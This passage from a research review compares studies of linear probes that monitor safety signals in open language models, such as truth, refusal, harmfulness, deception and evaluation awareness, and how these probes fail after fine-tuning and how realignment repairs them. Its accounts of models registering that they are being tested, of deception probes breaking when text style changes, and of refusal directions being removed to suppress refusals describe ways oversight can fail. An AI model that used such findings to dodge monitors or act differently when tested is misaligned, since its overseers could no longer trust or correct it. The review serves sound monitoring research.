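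Its choice of layer is also not very precise. In Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regressions on the selected layer and the three layers on either side all scored between 0.847 and 0.856 on TriviaQA. On PsiLoQA, the score fell from 0.885 at the selected layer to 0.792 one layer later, then returned to 0.856. A signal is unlikely to weaken for only one layer, so the dip probably comes from an unstable fit.

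### Reading at the end of the first sentence

Moving the probe to another token produced a larger gain, shown in the last column of the table. Reading at the exact answer is difficult in practice, because finding that word usually takes a second language model or the correct answer. Wang and colleagues instead cut each reply after its first sentence and read the last token that remained. A simple program can do this, as long as it ignores the full stops in decimals and abbreviations such as "Dr.".

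This raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.15, more than the 0.12 between the best and worst of the seven rules for choosing a layer. The gain for Mistral was only 0.02, because Mistral usually stopped after one sentence and the cut changed little. Llama often kept writing until it reached the limit of 30 tokens, repeating itself or drifting to another subject. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes", so a probe on the last token would read the model's state after it had contradicted its first answer.

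Before the cut, errors seemed much easier to detect in Mistral (AUROC 0.853) than in Llama (0.725). After it, Llama scored slightly higher, and the two models' curves over the layers became noticeably more alike. Part of the apparent difference in where the models carry the signal was therefore due to when each model stopped writing.

The method suits these tests because the models were told to answer as briefly as possible and usually gave the answer in the first sentence. A model that reasons at length before answering would probably need a different cutoff.

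### Three models reading answers written for them

Lee and colleagues avoided rambling replies by giving their three base models prewritten answers, some factual and some hallucinated. Their finding that the signal lies deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B comes from these answers. The best layers for each dataset were as follows.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
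| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The last layer averaged an AUROC of 0.918, which is 0.034 below the best layer. Kazei's correctness probes peaked in the same order in smaller and differently trained models, at a relative depth of 0.64 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.46 in Llama 3.2 3B. That agreement is only weak support, because every layer from 10 to 28 in Qwen3-1.7B scored within one standard deviation of the peak.

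The layers in this table may also not apply to a model's own errors, since the models had not made these mistakes themselves. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction from the supplied answers and applied it to 817 answers the model had written. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one from the supplied answers, with a cosine of −0.095. A developer who wants to catch a model's own errors should therefore fit the probe, and choose its layer, using answers that model wrote.

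## Why the depth differs: shared order, size, architecture and training

Lee and colleagues found the signal for hallucinated answers clearly deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. The layers that Arditi and colleagues chose for refusal were spread over half the depth of a model, but the best layers for truth stayed within a narrow range. Harder tasks push a signal deeper within one model, but task difficulty cannot explain a gap between models that read the same examples. Researchers have proposed size, architecture and training as causes. Any large gap is surprising, because other evidence suggests that separately trained models build similar representations in the same order.

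### The same sequence in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Positions in one model's activation vectors don't correspond to positions in another's, so the study compared which texts produce similar activations at each layer.

Their measure is called mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each text, one finds the k other texts with the closest activations at a layer of each model, then calculates the fraction of those k neighbours that the two layers share. If k is 2, and the nearest neighbours of text A are B and C in one model but B and D in the other, the layers share one neighbour out of two, so A scores 0.5. The similarity of the two layers is the average score over all texts.

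Wolfram and Schein found each text's 10 nearest neighbours among 2,048 web texts, using activations at the last token. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 neighbours. Two random sets of 10 would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers, and the difference was statistically significant even after accounting for the similarity between adjacent layers.

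If all models pass through the same stages, a signal that depends on one stage should appear at a similar relative depth in each of them. The narrow range of depths for truth fits this prediction, but the correspondence is only approximate. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B match well, although their relative depths, 0.31 and 0.48, differ by 0.17.

The correspondence between layers is also uneven when models differ greatly in size. The early layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B appear to match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers do work that any model needs, such as parsing the text. Bao and colleagues found the best layer for truth at layer 13 in Mistral-7B and layer 33 in Llama-3.1-70B. These layers are at about the same relative depth, whereas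 the one-to-one pattern would give them nearly the same layer number.

### Whether general similarity predicts one narrow signal

A text's neighbours depend on whatever dominates its activation, and a safety signal may be a small part of that activation. For example, many of the ice-climbing text's shared neighbours at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

The measure can reveal very little about a weak signal. Suppose statements differ by whole units in coordinates that describe their subject, and by 0.1 in a coordinate that tracks truth. A true and a false statement one unit apart in subject are then √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005 apart, compared with exactly 1 without the truth coordinate. That coordinate therefore affects the ranking of neighbours only when they are otherwise equally distant. A second model without it could have nearly the same neighbours, although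 a truth probe would reach an AUROC of 1.0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

How similar two models look also depends on the texts used to compare them. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar neighbours at all depths, but on prompts that test instruction following, they were much less similar in the later layers. Safety monitors are mostly used on requests and replies, which are more like those prompts than like news articles. The 24 models also came only from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the research institute TII. They include no Qwen model, although the clearest difference in depth so far is between Qwen and Llama.

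Methods that depend on finding the right layer have also worked very unevenly across families. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, compares the next-token predictions at the last layer and an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. On one score from a benchmark of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, left Llama 3 8B at 0.49 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. In models such as Llama 3 8B, the probabilities of right and wrong answers jumped at the same layer, so the earlier layer offered no useful contrast.

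Da Silva and colleagues also tried function vectors, which replace worked examples of a task with a single vector added at one layer. They searched over layers and settings, but only 52% of model-task combinations reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks.

These results do not refute a shared order, because adding a vector tests where a model can be steered rather than where a signal can be read. But they limit what a developer can infer from that order. It makes the same relative depth a sensible first place to try a probe in a new model, but general similarity cannot show that this depth is right for a particular signal.

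### Evaluation awareness in 11 models

The most detailed evidence on size concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal information that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that this signal grows stronger with size and is usually easiest to read in the early to middle layers. Two large models were exceptions, with the signal peaking at layer 3 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 2 in Qwen-2.5-32B.

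Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family.

| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
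| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

As Qwen grows from 1.5B to 32B parameters, its peak moves from almost the last layer to almost the first. Gemma's peak moves less, and the two small Llama models both peak near the middle. Manek cautiously suggests that small models rely on local cues that separate only after much processing, while large models represent the test setting early, as a property of the whole prompt.

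Manek's probe design suggests a simpler explanation. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean activations for test and deployment versions of 203 synthetic prompts, taken at the final answer token, such as "A" or "B". Manek scored 400 other prompts by projecting every token onto this direction and averaging the results. Layers are numbered from 1, and the probe reads the residual stream before each layer's attention step. In the 48-layer Qwen 14B, a depth of 0.021 is therefore 1/48, which corresponds to the token embeddings before any layer has added to them. In the 64-layer 32B model, 0.031 is 2/64, which corresponds to the stream after one layer.

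In a Qwen model, a starting vector depends only on its own token. A direction computed from these vectors can therefore reflect only the difference between answer tokens such as "A" and "B", and a prompt's score is an average over its words that ignores their order. An AUROC of 0.754 from such a score shows that the test and deployment prompts use different vocabulary, not that a 14B model recognises a test at an earlier layer than a 3B model does. The only change with size may be that the later layers of the larger models did no better than the starting vectors.

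Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, but this does not rule out cues in the wording. Gemma 2 27B's early peak is also hard to distinguish from chance, because its AUROC of 0.586 is the highest across all layers and, with 200 prompts of each kind, has a standard error of about 0.03. Without the three early peaks in large models, peak depth does not change steadily with model size in Manek's data.

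Newer models add a further reason for doubt, because the depth at which researchers find a signal can depend on which tokens they read, even within one model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Olmo3 and Gemma4. They took each direction from 16 pairs of prompts that began "You are talking to a real user:" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", then tested it on real user conversations and benchmark prompts. Every model had a layer with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards, but when they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt.

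### Size effects for other signals

High-stakes probes seem to show that larger models carry a signal earlier, but the two groups compared here chose their layers differently. Bajwa and Poesio used the AUROC of a difference of means and chose layer 20 of 32 in an 8B Llama model, a relative depth of 0.63. McKenzie and colleagues, who had assembled the training data, used the accuracy of a logistic regression and chose layer 31 of 80 in a 70B model, a relative depth of 0.39. Size had a clearer effect on probe quality. McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.916 on a 70B model, so nearly all the gain came between 8B and 27B.

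The Pythia family is a better test of the effect of size, because its developers trained every model on the same data in the same order. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the best relative depth for detecting hallucinations was 0.45 in Pythia-160M, 0 (the starting vectors) in Pythia-410M, 0.47 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.25 in Pythia-6.9B. These four values show no trend with size, although the paper describes the best layer as varying systematically with scale. The paper also warns that the 0 may come from a fault in extracting the activations. In the older GPT-2 family, the best depth rose from 0.09 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest, the opposite of what the high-stakes comparison suggests.

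The examples used to train a probe can also create an apparent size effect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which share one general design. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but performed much worse when the style of the text changed, and at first the results seemed to get worse with model size. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not used in training. Detection was nearly perfect at both 4B and 27B, so the decline with size was an artefact of narrow training data.

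Kumar also found that probes trained on one kind of deception failed on another, and traced this to differences in direction rather than a poor choice of layer. A comparison of model sizes that reports only peak layers would miss this.

The results for refusal and truth don't support a general rule linking model size to depth either. In Arditi and colleagues' data, the largest Qwen model had the deepest refusal layer in its family, while the largest Llama-2 model had the shallowest in its own. The best relative depth for truth barely changed with size. Size can strengthen a signal, but no published comparison shows that it shifts the signal's relative depth in a consistent direction.

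### What researchers know about architecture

"Architecture" covers many design choices, and researchers often use the word for any difference between model families. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, report that the location of safety features depends on architecture. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT the same questions, translated into eight languages. They searched every layer for sparse-autoencoder features whose activity before the reply predicted whether it would be harmful.

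These features carried almost no information in the early layers of any model and usually peaked in the last third. For English prompts, the features that predicted harmful replies peaked at layer 19 of 32 in Llama (a relative depth of 0.59), 21 of 28 in Qwen (0.75) and 40 of 42 in Gemma (0.95). In most languages, those predicting harmful replies peaked before those predicting harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, but after them in Gemma.

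The three models also differ in training, though, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture. According to the study, Meta aligned Llama with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, Alibaba gave Qwen two stages of reinforcement learning, and Google's training of Gemma also included distillation and merging several models. The autoencoders differed too, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Google's published ones for Gemma.

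Da Silva and colleagues looked for individual design choices linked to the uneven results of their three methods. They found no pattern in the number of layers or attention heads, vocabulary size, vector length, type of attention, activation function or context length. Gemma 2 9B was the one clear exception. When they converted its early activations into next-token predictions, the top token already had a probability of nearly 1.0, unlike in other models. They say the likely reason is distillation, which would make this difference an effect of training.

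For designs that depart further from the standard transformer, the evidence is very thin:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** divide each feedforward part into many blocks and use only a few of them for each token. Chaudhary and colleagues measured evaluation awareness at every layer of one such model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its peak AUROC depended strongly on the chat template, and there was no otherwise identical model without experts for comparison.
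- **State-space models** carry a running summary of the text forward and do without attention. Wolfram and Schein cite a comparison of Pythia-160M with the state-space model Mamba-130M, in which layers at similar depths tended to be more alike. It concerned general features in two very small models, not a safety signal.
- **Hybrid models** combine attention with state-space layers. There appears to be no published layer-by-layer comparison of truth, harmfulness, refusal or error signals in them.
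- **Normalisation** rescales each vector before a part of the layer reads it. Its placement could plausibly change how readable a signal is as the residual stream grows, but no study seems to have varied it while holding the rest of the model fixed.

Nobody can therefore say yet whether architecture moves these signals. The observed differences between families are compatible with a large effect and with none.

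### What post-training preserves and what it changes

Training is easier to study because a base model and its successors share their architecture, size and most of their training data. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two successors. Meta made one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The research institute Ai2 made the other by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies.

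They first looked at where factual knowledge affects the output. They gave each model a false statement, replaced one activation with the matching activation from a true statement, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where activations influence the answer. The maps for the base model and Meta's post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, so post-training left the depth of this knowledge almost unchanged.

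The truth direction was equally stable. Du and colleagues fitted difference-of-means probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's probe did about as well as the Instruct model's own. Its largest loss was 2.3 percentage points, on statements about animals, and it did 3.8 points better on Spanish translations. The base model's truth direction also steered the Instruct model's answers as well as that model's own direction did.

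Refusal was different. The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests when the researchers removed a refusal direction, and how often it refused harmless requests when they added one.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself | 0.01 | 1.00 |
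| Ai2's fine-tuned model | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in Meta's successor. The direction from Ai2's model worked much better there, although neither successor descends from the other. This suggests that both kinds of post-training produced refusal in partly similar ways. The base model's direction still affected Ai2's model, where adding it led to refusals of 85% of harmless requests.

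Part of the difference may arise because the base direction, the gap between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, reflects harm more than refusal. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token separately for each model, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference in position rather than in direction. The results still show that a training recipe can leave one safety signal in place and rebuild another in the same model.

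Checkpoints from several stages of post-training can show when such a change happens. Heidari and colleagues tracked evaluation awareness through four versions of Olmo3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and a final reasoning model. The cosine between the base model's direction for evaluation awareness and the later models' directions was 0.72 in the 7B model (an angle of about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34 degrees). Among the three later versions it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees), so almost all the change in this direction happened during supervised fine-tuning.

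### Refusal under three training methods

Du and colleagues compared models that different organisations had trained on different data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to a controlled experiment by training the models themselves. They started from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and applied three methods to each:

- supervised fine-tuning on example replies;
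- the same kind of fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision to answer or refuse;
- ORPO, a form of preference training that teaches the model to favour a chosen reply over a rejected one.

The measure at each layer was the length of the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the average activation length at that layer. The division matters because residual stream activations usually get longer with depth, and a difference of length 2 is large when activations have length 10 but small when they have length 100.

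After plain fine-tuning and after ORPO, this relative difference peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and layers 22 to 30 in Qwen. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it rose gradually through both models without a sharp peak. The shape of the curve therefore depended on the training method, even with the same base model. In Gemma, ORPO produced an unusually large difference in the late layers, so the effect of a method also depended on the model.

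The refusal directions showed a similar split. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning. The parts of the model that produce refusal also changed. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal under every method, with an effect of −0.33 after plain fine-tuning, −0.20 after fine-tuning with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After fine-tuning with reasoning, the feedforward part of layer 31 had the largest effect, +0.90 in favour of refusal.

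This is the best evidence that post-training can change where refusal appears, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the training data differed. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety, while Nguyen and colleagues trained ORPO on a different set of 11,179 prompts because it needs pairs of replies. Second, the trained models behaved very differently, so some of the internal differences may only reflect how often each model refuses. Attacks from one benchmark succeeded against Llama 34% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 7% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 1% after ORPO.

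Their measure also ignores the spread within each class, so the layer with the largest difference may not be the best for a monitor. Each combination of model and method seems to have had only one training run. Even between two evaluation runs of the same Gemma model, refusal results differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

Repeated training runs matter because models that look alike can respond differently to the same later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of one model, which differed only in the data used at the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates, general ability and instruction following were within a few points of each other. Their refusal rates then diverged after identical preference training. With three runs per branch, a statistic that compares variation between branches with variation between runs rose from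 3.3 to 16.4. The experiment measured behaviour, not depth, but it shows that a difference in earlier training can stay hidden until a later stage.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in pretraining data, vocabulary, design and number of layers, and their instruction-tuned versions also differ in post-training. A difference in depth between them therefore has at least four possible causes. Manek acknowledges this problem for evaluation awareness, and it applies equally to the single difference in depth that Lee and colleagues report.

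Varying the causes independently would solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a signal peaks at these relative depths.

| | Training recipe A | Training recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Large model | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Across all four combinations of size and recipe, changing the recipe moves the peak by 0.20 and changing the size moves it by 0.02. Someone who compares only the small model from recipe A with the large model from recipe B finds a gap of 0.22 and may wrongly attribute all of it to size.

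A full experiment would pretrain small and large models on the same data in the same order, with the same vocabulary. At each size, some would be ordinary transformers and others would use mixture-of-experts layers. Three random starts for each combination would give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 base models. Applying two post-training recipes to each would give 24 post-trained models. Larger models usually have both more layers and longer vectors, so another set of models would have to vary those separately.

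The researchers would then probe every model in the same way. For refusal, they would also need successors that refuse at similar rates, or at least a test on requests that all of them refuse. A factor counts as a cause of the depth difference only if probing at another model's best relative depth loses more AUROC than it does between two models that differ only in their random start.

Parts of this experiment need no new pretraining. The Pythia models already vary in size with the data held fixed, and the Olmo3 checkpoints separate the stages of post-training. Repeating Nguyen and colleagues' nine training runs with several random starts would test the post-training method at modest cost. Testing architecture, however, would require pretraining new models that differ only in their design, probably at around a billion parameters to keep the cost down, and then checking whether the result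 holds at larger sizes.

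## Reusing a probe on a later version of the same model

Further training can change a signal's direction while leaving it at the same depth, so an old probe may fail even at the right layer. To check whether the probe still works, a researcher can apply it to the later version's activations at the same layer and compare its AUROC with its AUROC on the earlier version.

Tsatsos found that harmfulness probes kept nearly all of their AUROC on later versions of the same model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning substantially reduced probe performance in nearly half of the cases tested. Much of the disagreement arises because the probes detect different signals.

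### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos's 450 prompts, which share alarming words, come from XSTest, a public test set. For each base model, Tsatsos fitted a logistic regression to the average activation over each prompt's last eight tokens, then applied it unchanged to a distilled successor and an instruction-tuned one. The "turn" in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. A model's safety direction runs from its mean activation on harmless prompts to its mean activation on harmful ones.

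| Base model | Successor | Turn | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
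| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the size of the turn. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. A new probe fitted on the successor still did slightly better than the old one, scoring 0.006 to 0.033 higher on XSTest. The old probe could do worse than a new one without falling below its original AUROC because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than their base models do.

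AUROC also falls more on some kinds of prompt than the averages show. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on the distilled model fell by 0.019 on average. It fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy, but rose slightly on average across the other six groups.

Tsatsos also tested the old probe on models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. The probe worked, but these models' activations had barely changed, so the result shows little about heavier reinforcement learning.

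### Why a turned direction can still separate the classes

Suppose the mean harmful and mean harmless activations in a base model are 2 units apart along the horizontal axis, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses only the horizontal coordinate. Further training then turns the line between the means by 30 degrees without changing its length. The horizontal gap becomes

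2 × cos 30° = 2 × 0.866 = 1.73,

and a vertical gap of 2 × sin 30° = 1 appears, which the probe ignores. It therefore keeps 87% of the separation, although the direction has moved by a third of a right angle.

The loss in AUROC is smaller still. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the example, d falls from 2 to 1.73 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. A turn of 60 degrees would lower it to 0.76, and a turn of 90 degrees would reduce the probe to guessing.

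A turn of 17 to 35 degrees leaves the old and new directions similar, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Distillation also turned 38 directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by comparable amounts, so the turn is not specific to safety.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieves, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. This is probably because part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score. On the instruction-tuned models, the results showed no consistent difference from the prediction. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe itself.

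### Alarming words and a threshold that moves

A probe that detects only alarming vocabulary could also keep working after a change of model, because the words in the prompts stay the same. To check for this, Tsatsos fitted classifiers to the text alone. The best one used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The smallest margin was 0.03, for Llama-3.1-8B, so the wording alone could account for most of what that probe detected on the new prompts.

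OR-Bench includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of them, compared with 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. These probes respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds, and they keep this fault when reused on a later version of the model.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, even though their AUROC on OR-Bench hardly fell, and rose in two families. A shift in all the scores would explain this. If further training adds 1 to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0 now also flags the prompts that used to score between −1 and 0. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore set its threshold again for the new model.

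The threshold also depends on the prompts used to set it. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

### Twelve updates and 2,520 tests

Duan studied smaller changes that a company might make to a model already in use. Some were forms of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The others used LoRA adapters, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and, for each weight matrix, trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. Duan trained separate adapters for following instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal information.

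The experiment covered Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five versions of each probe, fitted on different subsamples of the data. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations. For each combination, Duan fitted a probe before the update and tested it unchanged on the updated model. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a "big drop".

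| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only, two other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter kept separate from the model | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
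| Adapter trained on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve what a model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the losses come from the training rather than from how the company runs the adapter.

The percentages are less precise than 2,520 cells would suggest, because the five versions of each probe share most of their training data and the merged adapters nearly duplicate the separate ones. The percentages also don't estimate how many monitors would fail in practice, since Duan weighted every layer equally and a developer would normally choose a good one.

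### Privacy probes and a ceiling on AUROC

The four monitors differed sharply. The last column of the next table applies the bell-curve formula to Duan's medians, so it is only approximate.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (XSTest prompts) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 92% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 88% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 88% |
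| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 69% |

The ranking partly reflects how well each probe worked at the start. When the AUROC is close to 1, the classes are so far apart that losing some separation reorders few pairs. By the bell-curve formula, a probe that starts at 0.993 must turn by about 50 degrees to have a big drop, compared with about 36 degrees for one that starts at 0.848. Big drops were much more common for the harmfulness probes than for the high-stakes probes, although both kept about the same share of their separation.

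The privacy probes are outliers by either measure. They detect whether a text contains personal information, and Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces such a narrow feature more easily than a broad one like harmfulness. The adapters trained to remove personal information probably contribute to the loss, but they cannot explain all of it, because privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 on average under each of the three updates that Duan later used to test repairs.

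The labels for the "refusal" monitor mark whether a request is harmful, not whether the model declines it, so in this report's terms it is a second harmfulness monitor. Its stability does not show that a probe for the refusal signal would survive fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that a base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that such a probe might not.

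### Repairing a probe without labels

A probe can fail on an updated model even though the model still encodes the signal. Duan fitted new probes on the updated model in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but in a different direction.

Duan's repair keeps the old probe and changes the activations it receives. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt. From these pairs, one fits a matrix A that turns the new activations back into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores a new activation x as

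score = w·(Ax) + b.

In the example with the 30-degree turn, A would rotate every activation back by 30 degrees, turning the gap of (1.73, 1) between the class means back into (2, 0). Fitting A requires no labels because activations from the two versions can be matched by prompt.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, using separate prompts to fit A. In 105 cells, the old probe had lost too little performance to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The best realignment restored the privacy probes to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Performance was much worse when Duan mismatched the pairs or used a random rotation, so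 the repair depends on correct pairing.

The method requires the old model, or at least its saved activations. A developer still needs some labelled examples to confirm that the repair worked.

Duan also trained a predictor to identify which probes would fail, using only information available before testing them on the updated model. For kinds of update absent from its training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. The predictor's advantage was small for a language model absent from its training data, so a developer can use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

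### Reconciling the two results

The experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | Four base models, 7B to 32B | Two instruction-tuned models, 2B and 7B |
| Change | Distillation or full instruction tuning | Quantization or small adapters |
| Monitors | Harmful requests (XSTest) | XSTest and three others |
| Prompt format | Plain text | Chat template |
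| Token | Average of the last eight | Last token only |
| Layer | Chosen for accuracy on the base model | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 |
| Main result | Average change for each successor | Share of cells with a big drop |

The choice of monitor explains much of the gap. Only 16 of Duan's 768 big drops followed quantization, so the rate of big drops after fine-tuning must be between 8% and 12% for the XSTest monitor and between 82% and 86% for the privacy monitor. On the prompts that both studies used, big drops were uncommon in Duan's data and absent from Tsatsos's averages.

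Other studies also found that reuse depends on the property. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, fitted probes on base models to predict their answers to questions that instruction-tuned models often refuse, such as the average IQ in a country. On the instruction-tuned versions, these probes often worked about as well as new ones, but some failed clearly, especially for political figures and invented names. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), probes that detect attempts to extract private information lost accuracy at most layers between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, but stayed accurate at several later layers. Tsatsos's models had also changed through instruction tuning, which again points to the monitor as a cause.

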